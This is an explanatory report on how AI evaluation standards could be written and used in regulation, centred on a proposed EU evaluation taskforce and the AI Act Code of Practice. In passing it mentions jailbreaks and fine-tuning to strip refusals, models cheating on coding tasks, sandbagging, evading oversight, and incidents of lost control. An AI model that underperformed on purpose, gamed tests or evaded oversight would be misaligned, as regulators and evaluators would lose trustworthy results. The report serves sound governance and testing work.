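# Evaluation standards for AI governance: what a standards taskforce can specify and how evaluations feed into regulation

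## What evaluations and standards are, and how a test result reaches a regulator

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of an AI model, or of a system that contains one. It may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it affects the people who use it. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent firms run them too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires evaluations from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the class behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. An evaluation standard is a written, shared specification of how to design, run, report or check such tests.

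El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish evaluation from risk assessment, two things people often confuse. In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies possible harms, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides what it will accept. An evaluation tests whether a given failure happens, how often, and under what conditions. Without a risk assessment, a score doesn't show whether the result is acceptable, because nobody has decided what would count as too high.

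### Kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software grades. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. Others call for free-form answers, which a second AI model marks against a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan, gives practical advice on running benchmarks in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper recommends checking a sample of the machine's marks against human judgement. It also warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to know.

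In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce something harmful, often with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing) or fine-tuning (brief extra training that can remove refusals). Much of the testing of safeguards takes this form. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming because it usually stops as soon as harmful text appears, without testing whether a user could act on the text or whether an ordinary web search would have served as well.

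In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the AI, then measure the difference in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to run these studies as rigorous trials like those in medicine, and criticises the lack of a settled meaning for "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but when it does, it is referring to the improvement of one model version over another.

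Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and have it work through many steps alone. For example, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network in 32 steps and one on an industrial control system in seven.

All of these can measure capability. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) defines capability as how a model could behave in real use, and alignment, its term for propensity, as how it would behave. A model that can write working malware may refuse every request to do so, and one that is poor at hacking may still cheat on its coding assignments.

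The difference also affects the mathematics. The usual statistical models of testing assume that more ability always means more success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can be too weak or too strong. A model with too little caution helps a poisoner, while one with too much won't tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Their statistical model therefore gives the highest chance of success inside an "ideal band", with failure on either side. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method beyond its first four traits, which included risk aversion and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

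### Kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers documents with very different authors and very different legal force.

A consensus standard comes from a standards body, typically a private non-profit that convenes experts, mostly from industry. The main international bodies are ISO and IEC, which have worked jointly on AI standards since 2017, and the engineers' association IEEE. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Companies adopt these standards by choice. Governments can also write their own standards and make them binding, sometimes in great detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the US federal standard for child car seats, which is over 18,000 words long and specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummy's clothes.

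A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write to support a particular EU law. A company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is optional, because a company may prove compliance another way.

A code of practice is also voluntary, but it is developed differently. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the AI Act's code on general-purpose models. Drafting took nine months and included several rounds of comment from providers and civil society, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. The part on evaluation is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance with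 the Act, though the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

Official guidance is written by a government body and is not binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for benchmark evaluation. The agency described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

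Finally, companies write frameworks for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their logic as if-then: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The details vary considerably. In the versions that the report tabulates, Meta will not release a model that reaches its "high" tier and will stop development at "critical", while xAI sets its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. These frameworks can still have a role in regulation, because providers that sign the EU code commit to having one. The evaluation non-profit METR offers a free template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code.

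### What a standard can govern

A standard may apply to the test, the tester, the report, or the level of risk that society will accept. NIST's draft covers the test. ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard on the competence of testing laboratories, covers the tester. The Safety & Security Chapter also sets out who is qualified to evaluate a model, such as someone with a doctorate relevant to the risk or three years of directly relevant work. STREAM, a 2025 framework for evaluations of chemical and biological threats, covers the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, lists what any evaluation report should document: the system version, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to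 a risk.

Standards bodies can specify how to measure risk more easily than how much risk is acceptable. A committee of engineers can agree on how to measure the chance that a model helps a criminal, but deciding how much of that chance the public should bear is a political matter, which standards bodies are reluctant to settle. In *Role of Standards* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that a standard that explains how to measure risk but sets no limit remains useful over time, but complying with it does not mean that anyone has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. NTIA concluded that this needs a separate legal requirement. The agency also noted that standards bodies publish both requirements, which contain "shall", and guidelines, which contain "should" or "may", and that guidelines alone do not make a compliance regime.

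### From legal duty to action

An invented case shows how the pieces connect. A provider wants to release a new model, and the worry is cybercrime.

| Link | In the invented case | What a standard could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The law obliges the provider to evaluate the model for serious risks | Normally nothing: legislators decide which models the duty covers |
| Risk scenario | A criminal with little training uses the model to seize a hospital's network | Which scenarios every provider must consider |
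| Construct | The ability to get from one stolen password to control of an office network, without expert help | The definition, and what it leaves out |
| Test | The model attacks 40 simulated networks, five times each | Number of tasks, tools, computing budget, safeguards on or off |
| Score | 70 of 200 attempts succeed, or 35% | The formula and the margin of error |
| Threshold | 40% | The level, and how much safety margin to leave |
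| Action | Below 40%, general release; at 40% or above, vetted customers only, with monitoring | What must follow, who decides, and how soon |

The construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. The threshold is the level at which a stated action must follow.

On these figures the provider may release the model to everyone. But suppose that the 70 successes fell on 22 of the 40 networks. Then the model broke into 55% of the networks at least once, and a patient criminal needs only one success. One line about how to add up the results would reverse the decision, even though the runs are the same. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the criterion (what counts as a good result) from the metric (the formula that turns it into a number), and warn that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer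 judge whether the formula suits the purpose. The Network advises evaluators to choose metrics that fit the objective, and gives worst-case statistics as an option for assessing risk. Sample size matters too, because with only 40 networks the 95% margin of error on the 35% average is about ten points or more in each direction, so even the average is not clearly below the threshold.

The regulator may see none of this until the end. Under the EU code, the provider writes the risk scenarios, runs the evaluations (usually with outside evaluators as well), defines the risk tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before putting the model on the market, it sends a report justifying that decision to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. So the provider fills in most of the middle rows of the table, and an official who wants to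 check the conclusion has to work backwards through them.

That official would be checking for four qualities, all of which the EU code requires in a full evaluation. The invented test can illustrate each.

- Internal validity is the degree to which a result is true of the test setting and not a product of faulty method. The 35% lacks it if the solutions to the 40 networks were in the model's training data.
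- External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. The 35% may have little if the simulated networks have no security staff watching them and real hospitals do.
- Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. A second laboratory with the same networks, software and settings should also land near 35%.
- Elicitation is the technical work, such as better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, that brings out the full ability of a model during a test. An evaluator who gives the model no hacking tools and reports 5% has probably measured the lack of tools.

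Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Paskov and colleagues treat it as part of external validity, while the Network and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treat the two as related but distinct.

Elicitation can change a score substantially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests that varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) agents could use on each task. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and a few tasks needed as many as 50 million. A laboratory with a limit below 10 million would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the model. A threshold of 40% therefore means little unless the token limit is also specified.

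There is no agreement on who should set evaluation standards. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing taskforce of independent researchers to write them and keep them current. The EU has put requirements into law and made a regulator responsible for checking compliance. Others would rely on voluntary guidance and consensus standards, or would set standards for auditors and their reports but not for test methods. Some think the science is too young for any binding standard yet. The choice depends heavily on three open questions: whether competent evaluators agree on good practice and can reproduce results, whether a test score shows anything about real-world risk, and what legal consequences a result can have.

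## The case for a standing taskforce that writes evaluation standards

By late 2024 the AI Office had still not settled how providers should carry out the evaluations that the AI Act requires. The office can demand information from a provider, ask for safety measures, remove a model from the market or impose fines, and an evaluation result could plausibly lead to any of these. In November 2024 Paskov and colleagues, three researchers at RAND and one at the think tank Interface, proposed a standing taskforce of vetted, independent researchers to write evaluation standards. They circulated the proposal as a short working paper before formal peer review and presented it at a workshop on machine learning and regulation.

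They chose the EU because no other jurisdiction could then require evaluations, and they hoped its standards would spread. Foreign governments might adopt them outright, and companies might change their practices everywhere to keep access to the EU, which by the estimates they cite makes up 15% to 22% of the AI market.

### Four qualities and the standards under them

The taskforce would write standards aimed at internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. For each quality, Paskov and colleagues list examples of what a standard might contain. Most of these examples only name topics, and someone would still have to write the rules.

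For internal validity, the list covers sample sizes, significance tests and statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. Power is easy to neglect. If a model can complete a dangerous task one time in twenty, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no success, and may then report that the model lacks the ability. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 attempts. A standard can set the number of attempts in advance. It can also require evaluators to disclose their settings, randomise the order of questions and provide evidence that the test questions were not in the training data. Paskov and colleagues cite studies in which rephrasing benchmark questions was enough to change the results substantially, and another in which scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, were noisy across ten runs with the same wording.

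External validity starts with a clear definition of the risk and help from experts in the field. The evaluator should record how the test environment differs from the real one and, in red-teaming, how they found and vetted the experts and how long those experts had with the model. The list also includes strong elicitation, using methods such as fine-tuning, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work over many steps) and attacks that exploit the model's internal workings. Meta's safety testing of Llama 3 is a cautionary example. Meta measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but did not test it after fine-tuning to remove its refusals, which users can do cheaply. A regulator can therefore learn little from a low compliance rate about what Llama 3 might do in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm.

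Reproducibility depends mostly on disclosure. To repeat an evaluation, a second laboratory needs the input data, the code, the hardware and software versions, and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices). If a step cannot be repeated exactly, the laboratory also needs the original outputs. Paskov and colleagues ask for "secure release" of this material. Security matters because test questions on the open web can end up in the next model's training data. They accept that reproducibility does not suit every evaluation, but they want evaluators to justify going without it.

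Portability is how easily different organisations can run the same evaluation on their own systems. Even a reproducible test may be a poor candidate for use in regulation if a second laboratory has to spend a month rebuilding the software first. Under the AI Act, at least three parties may evaluate a model: the provider, the AI Office, and independent experts the office appoints. Portable tests let outsiders check a provider's claims, and they lower compliance costs, which otherwise favour the largest companies.

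These standards concern software, which should be close to "plug and play", work with any model or agent design, and allow a test to run without revealing details of the model to the tester or of the test to the provider. Some of this software already existed in 2024. METR had published a common format for tasks and a platform for running them, and AISI had released Inspect, a toolkit for scoring models. However, software that works with every model may not elicit the best performance from any of them. Paskov and colleagues partly address this by asking that evaluators be able to add or remove enhancements, such as better prompts or tools, in a shared test.

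### Why the standards would have to keep changing

Paskov and colleagues argue that standards need revision and may even do harm without it. Models gain abilities, sometimes abruptly, and people find new ways to use and misuse them. Benchmark questions leak into training data, so scores rise on tests that no longer measure what they used to. A standard that names a particular benchmark will still require it after this happens, and evaluators with limited time will run it instead of a better test. Ordinary standard-setting is too slow to keep up. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the usual revision cycle takes years, while AI capabilities change in months. This is the case for a standing body rather than a committee that disbands after publishing a standard. Paskov and colleagues suggest updating standards about every twelve months, or sooner if experts formally alert the AI Office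 to a new risk.

Revision also has drawbacks, which they discuss less. A regulator will want to compare this year's model with last year's, and if the test has changed, the results won't be comparable unless someone runs the old models through the new test. A provider halfway through an evaluation needs to know which edition of the standard applies. Version numbers and transition periods would solve much of this. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies and found that versioned evaluation infrastructure and shared task libraries were among the solutions already emerging.

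### Duties, possible homes and access to models

The taskforce would publish standards for evaluations by providers, the AI Office and third-party evaluators, and identify cases in which a standard would not improve safety. It would also help maintain a list of systemic risks and describe the experiments that would show each risk to be present. It would approve third-party evaluators, review their fitness about once a year, and set rules of conduct for them on the model of the US body that oversees financial auditors. It would audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after a model's release.

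This last job is probably the largest and the most awkward. The taskforce would be part of the AI Act's institutions, yet it would audit evaluations done by the AI Office, the regulator. It would also judge evaluators by rules it had written. The proposal includes no appeal process for evaluators that lose their approval.

Paskov and colleagues identified two bodies in the Act that could host the taskforce. One is the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whose legal tasks include helping to develop "tools and methodologies for evaluating capabilities" of general-purpose models. Its members must be independent of AI providers, so industry could contribute only from outside. The other is the Advisory Forum, a broader body that admits industry experts and may set up sub-groups on specific questions. CEN, the European standards body, has a permanent seat on the Forum and a cooperation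 agreement with ISO, so the taskforce's work there might reach international standards more easily. The choice depends on whether one worries more that companies will capture the taskforce or that its members won't know how companies test their models. Paskov and colleagues preferred either body to leaving the work with providers, evaluators or the standards bodies, because the Panel and the Forum both have legal ties to the companies concerned.

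None of this would work without information from providers. Under the proposal, they would share descriptions of their training data and computing power, their benchmark scores, the model's responses, the elicitation procedures, and the tools available to the model during the test. They would also report the calendar time and staff hours spent on each evaluation, which is a simple way to spot perfunctory ones.

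Access to the model would go well beyond what a customer gets. It would include a version without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune, other models in the same family, separate components such as moderation filters, and the model's internals. Much of this is commercially sensitive, so Paskov and colleagues suggest legally binding confidentiality, secure rooms on the provider's premises, and controlled interfaces that allow deep testing without handing over the model.

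### Turning "use strong elicitation" into a clause

A requirement is auditable if an outsider can decide from evidence whether the provider met it. "Use strong elicitation" is sound advice, but it is too vague to audit because a provider that tried three prompts can call that strong. The following clause and its numbers are invented. It applies to the hacking test from the previous section (200 attempts, 35% success, a threshold of 40%).

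> A provider that relies on a capability test to justify releasing a model shall run the test on a version that refuses no more than 2% of attempts. It shall give the model the tools listed in the annex. It shall keep doubling the token limit until a doubling raises the success rate by less than five percentage points, and shall report the highest success rate it observed.

The provider must supply as evidence the record of the fine-tuning that removed the refusals, complete logs of every attempt (including attempts with set-ups it later abandoned), and the success rate at each token limit.

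The auditor counts the refusals, recalculates the success rates from the logs, confirms that the tools were present and working, and reruns a random sample of 20 attempts. The auditor does not have to judge whether the elicitation was strong.

For example, a provider might test only the version it plans to sell and report a success rate of 4%, when its logs record that the model refused 150 of the 200 attempts. That 75% refusal rate is over the 2% limit, so the provider would fail whatever its score. Meta's Llama 3 testing had the same flaw, and here an auditor could catch it by counting the refusals.

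A second provider removes the refusals properly. It records 27% at a limit of 10 million tokens and 35% at 20 million, then stops. This evaluation also fails, because the last doubling added eight points. The provider has to continue to 40 million tokens, where another eight-point gain would take the model over the threshold.

The clause still has gaps. Chance alone can move the score by several points between two batches of 200 attempts, so a provider may sometimes stop too early. The annex of tools will be out of date within months. A provider could also remove the refusals so clumsily that the model becomes worse at hacking, then report the low score, whether by mistake or on purpose. To address this, the drafters could require the altered version to do as well as the original on harmless programming tasks. But each fix makes the clause longer and the evaluation more expensive, and someone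 has to notice that the fix is needed. The need for this ongoing work is a better argument for a standing body than any general appeal to the pace of AI.

### What expertise cannot settle

A taskforce could write that clause and defend most of its numbers. It could specify refusal rates, tools, token limits, sample sizes, scoring formulas and the contents of a report. It could not settle the 40% threshold, which is a political choice about acceptable risk. Technical questions often have a companion of this kind:

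| What experts can work out | What somebody else has to decide |
|---|---|
| How much a model raises a novice's chance of completing a step towards a weapon | How much of that increase the public should bear |
| How many attempts it takes to detect a rare ability | Whether a 5% chance of missing it is low enough, given the cost of more attempts |
| How wide the margin of error is | Whether a provider may release a model when the margin straddles the threshold |
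| What access evaluators need to find hidden abilities | How much exposure of trade secrets is a fair price for finding them |
| Which experiments would reveal a given risk | Which harms belong on the list of systemic risks |

In practice, the columns overlap. Whoever writes "59 attempts" into a standard accepts a 5% chance of missing the ability. Choosing which risks to list is even more political. Paskov and colleagues' examples range from cyber attacks and biological weapons to inequality and environmental harm, and a taskforce that kept the official list current would have a large say in what the law is for. It would be sensible for the taskforce to state these choices openly and leave the most consequential ones to officials who answer to voters.

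### Assumptions and ways to fail

Paskov and colleagues state four assumptions on which the proposal rests:

1. Well-made evaluation standards can support risk assessment, risk reduction and governance.
2. Standards gain legitimacy and force when the institutions that develop them can also impose them.
3. A dedicated taskforce with many kinds of member will produce better standards than a scatter of separate, uncoordinated discussions.
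4. The benefits to governance and public safety outweigh the costs.

They offer arguments for these assumptions but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence, and they recommend gathering more through interviews, surveys, forecasts and impact evaluations. The second assumption looks the weakest for the bodies they chose to house the taskforce, the Panel and the Forum, because both are advisory. A taskforce in either would be close to the Commission, which has the power to mandate standards, but could not mandate them itself.

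Paskov and colleagues also describe how a taskforce might go wrong, beyond familiar problems such as funding and industry capture. It may fail to recruit good people because it cannot match industry salaries, cannot hire researchers with industry ties, or takes too long to hire anyone. They propose that it pay enough and have flexibility over hiring and working arrangements. Conflict-of-interest rules, transparency duties and the search for consensus may also slow it down, so they propose letting it design its own procedures from scratch. These proposals are reasonable, but they require the taskforce to be unlike most public bodies.

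Standards could also fail in two ways that leave things worse than before. They create work for evaluators, and too much of it could deter newcomers from a field already short of talent and discourage experiments with new methods. Standards could also create a false sense of security, leading people to relax or stop investing in other protections. This is a particular danger because it is hard to tell whether the standards are working.

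Paskov and colleagues offer no specific remedy for either. They recommend considering other approaches, alongside the taskforce or in place of it: regulating outcomes rather than methods, requiring companies to share more information, investing in shared testing infrastructure, holding open competitions to find new risks and tests, and paying bounties to people who discover vulnerabilities. Sharing information and infrastructure are the safer choices because they would help with or without a taskforce.

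### Audit standards boards

The taskforce follows an earlier and broader proposal. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued that creating auditing standards for AI was "actively harmful" because it multiplied inconsistent standards that nobody heeded. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, said only that current approaches "can be" harmful. In both papers they propose a board that issues guidance continually, as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board does when new accounting questions come up.

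One of their reasons is that academic proposals, company policies and regulations pile up, and no recognised group can currently declare any of them obsolete. Another is that fixed limits encourage gaming. If a model must score below some number on a risk scale, and safety costs money, companies have a reason to get as close to the number as they can.

Manheim and colleagues therefore favour principles over detailed rules. A company that must use a particular method uses it, reports that it complied and does nothing more, whereas a principle of transparency lets the company adopt a better method and explain why. But an auditor who has only a principle must again judge whether the company did enough, which is the problem the elicitation clause was meant to solve. Manheim and colleagues accept that some rules and minimum standards will be necessary, provided that a board can adapt them.

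Their board would look at much more than evaluations. They want auditors to examine the company as well as the model, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. This would include the company's register of known risks, its procedures for halting training and its employees' views on safety. They also want the board to coordinate across countries without being tied to a single government or law. The EU taskforce is narrower in both scope and jurisdiction, which probably makes it easier to set up.

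They hold that an audit should establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers. A company whose debts exceed its assets has not failed its financial audit, because the audit's job is to reveal the insolvency. Similarly, an AI audit can establish whether a developer trained on copyrighted books without ruling on whether that should be legal. But elsewhere in the article they write that standards groups should define tests that models must pass, with development or release halted if they fail. It is hard to see how a board could do that without setting requirements. They also leave the board's structure, funding and governance to a coalition that includes the AI companies, despite warning about corporate influence on standards.

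### What became of the taskforce idea

RAND continued the technical work in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which collects practices for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, drawing on fields such as statistics, psychology, economics and biology. It arranges them by stage (design, implementation, execution and documentation) and gives separate suggestions for benchmarks and human uplift studies. Portability is no longer one of the main qualities, but the later framework *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on RAND's suggestions among other guidance, includes it. RAND's intended readers include providers with duties under the AI Act, but the suggestions are voluntary.

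Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of models whose weights anyone can download, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices they propose, and most met none. The researchers set out these practices in the same publication, so the companies were not defying a known standard. Still, the gap between ordinary practice and their recommendations is wide, and publishing good advice may not close it.

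The EU now has both of the bodies that Paskov and colleagues had in mind. The Commission opened its search for Scientific Panel members on 16 June 2025, with evaluation methods in the remit (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed them on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, on renewable two-year terms. Most of them work in universities, and the Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. One member, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, commented on the taskforce paper before its release.

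The Panel's powers are much weaker than those of the proposed taskforce. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members take up tasks on their own initiative and requires publication of the Panel's opinions, except for confidential material. The Commission may also appoint members to carry out evaluations on its behalf. But the regulation gives the Panel no power to issue binding standards, approve third-party evaluators or audit a provider's results. To obtain documents from a provider, a member needs the support of a third of the Panel (20 people), and the AI Office may still refuse. If it agrees, only the member in charge of the task and the contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. A formal alert about a systemic risk needs a majority of the Panel (31 votes).

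These rules contain some of the failures that Paskov and colleagues feared. They wanted the taskforce to design its own procedures, but the Panel must agree its procedures with a secretariat provided by the AI Office and the Commission's research centre. They also wanted good pay, but Panel members receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for drafting an elicitation standard on their own initiative.

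So far the Panel has not written evaluation standards. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still "scoping" their initial work on evaluations, alongside cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. That work could grow into something like the taskforce, since the Panel has a legal mandate to help develop evaluation methods. The Panel had existed for less than six months at the time of that meeting, so it is too early to rule the idea out.

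The Advisory Forum seems a less likely home for the taskforce. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) counts 174 members, and the forum's remit includes standardisation. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that, at its meeting on 16 November 2026, the forum elected two co-chairs, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for advice.

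Checking results is at least as pressing as writing standards. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Paskov and colleagues wanted the taskforce to do that auditing. The main written requirements are in Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published almost eleven months before it appointed the Panel.

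## The case for requirements set in law and checked by a regulator, as in the European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and document the results. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 does not list specific tests, and it does not set a minimum sample size or a score that a model must stay below.

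Supporters of this design think those omissions are right. They believe the law should name the qualities an evaluation must have and leave the methods to providers, and a regulator should be able to check the results by testing the model itself.

A legal duty binds companies that would never volunteer. Careful testing costs money and can delay a release by weeks, so without a common duty, a company that tests properly is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. Rules that set the qualities an evaluation must have also go out of date more slowly than rules that prescribe methods. "Bring out the model's full ability" will still be a sensible rule when today's prompts and tools are obsolete. And a provider that finds a better method can adopt it without waiting for a committee.

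The power to test is probably the most important part. A provider that reports on its own model has an interest in a reassuring report, and it will be more careful if an official can obtain the model and rerun the test. Tax collection works in much the same way, where most people file their own returns and the authority audits a few of them.

This argument assumes that the requirements are precise enough for a provider to fail them and that the regulator sometimes tests. The duties in Article 55 are binding, but the detailed requirements are in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent provider that has not signed. A provider that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies and, according to the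 Commission's guidelines, can expect more requests for information.

### Appendix 3, clause by clause

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, expands Article 55's short duty to evaluate into five parts. The appendix applies to the full assessment a provider completes before putting a model on the market, but not to lighter tests during development, such as automated benchmarks at set points in training.

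**Rigour.** Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Portability is not required. The Code's glossary suggests ways to show each required quality, and these closely resemble the lists that Paskov and colleagues published eight months earlier, including the items on statistical power and the secure release of test materials. It adds others, such as reading the model's attempts in detail and measuring its ability to evade oversight. The suggestions are only examples. A provider "may" show internal validity with a large enough sample, but the Code does not specify a size.

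**Elicitation.** The provider must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. At a minimum, the Code requires testers to test the model with tools and software equivalent to those it is likely to have in real use, and to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the provider's own risk scenarios.

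The second minimum is cleverly drafted because it ties the testing effort to the threat. If the scenario is a lone criminal with little training attacking a hospital, testers should try whatever such a person could find or afford, such as published jailbreaks and cheap fine-tuning. They should try a lot more if the attacker is a well-funded criminal gang. But the provider writes the scenarios, which only have to be "appropriate", so a provider that assumes weak attackers has less testing to do.

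The evaluation must examine whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely they are to weaken in future. It must include attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The depth of testing depends on how much the provider's case for release relies on the safeguards. For example, a provider that relies on its model refusing to hack must test those refusals more thoroughly than a provider whose model is unable to hack.

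A tester can qualify with a doctorate or three years of relevant work, or by having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used. These qualifications are "indicative", so equivalent experience also counts.

Testers need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, the raw scores used to choose each word, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive relevant information about the training data, the test sets and past evaluation results. Their budget must cover repeat runs and the engineering needed to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

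Evaluators also need time to design the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A provider that allows ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but it would have to explain why it allowed less time. In practice, a number given only as an example tends to become the default.

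The provider must also have qualified external evaluators test the model, with similar access and resources. They need expertise in the risk, technical experience of evaluations and proper information security. They must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. The definition leaves open whether a large evaluation fee would count as financial dependence.

There are two exemptions. One is for models no more dangerous than an existing one, under Appendix 2. The other is for providers that look for qualified evaluators but fail to appoint any. These providers must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

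After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally it cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Appendix 2 can exempt the provider from this duty too.

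### What an auditor could check

Most parts of Appendix 3 contain something auditable and something that is not.

| Part of the Code | What evidence can settle | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Whether a second team gets consistent results from the same materials | Whether the sample was "large enough" |
| Elicitation | Whether the model had the tools it has in the provider's own products | Whether the techniques were "at least state-of-the-art", and what an attacker could manage |
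| Safeguards | Whether testers tried jailbreaks and fine-tuning | Whether they tried hard enough, since depth need only be "appropriate" |
| Team | Degrees, publications and years of work | Whether other experience is "equivalent" |
| Access and time | Which versions testers received, and for how many days | Whether access, staff and computing budget were "adequate" |
| External evaluators | Whether any took part, who owns them, and when the public call opened | Whether a rejected applicant was "adequately qualified" |

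The auditable items are mostly about people, dates and access. Most items on the quality of the test are in the right-hand column. Appendix 3 has no clause like the invented one on doubling the token limit, which would let an auditor fail a provider by reading its logs.

The glossary helps only a little. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as working best, so the industry's own habits set the baseline. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose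 these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

The vague terms may become more precise with use. A provider that relies on a state-of-the-art method for compliance must keep a written justification for choosing it, and the AI Office can ask to see that justification. The Office also receives reports from every signatory with a model in this class, so it can compare them. Suppose four providers let their models use 50 million tokens on each hacking task and a fifth stops at 5 million. The fifth would struggle to justify calling its method state of the art. Signatories have also agreed to read the Code in line with any guidance from the Office, so the Office could publish specific minimums without amending the text. This reasonably answers the objection, but it relies on an active regulator with technical staff, and it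 helps little if all the providers test badly in the same way.

### Appendix 2 and the reference model

Fully testing every minor release would waste effort, so Appendix 2 lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment and have a report on file with the AI Office, or have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

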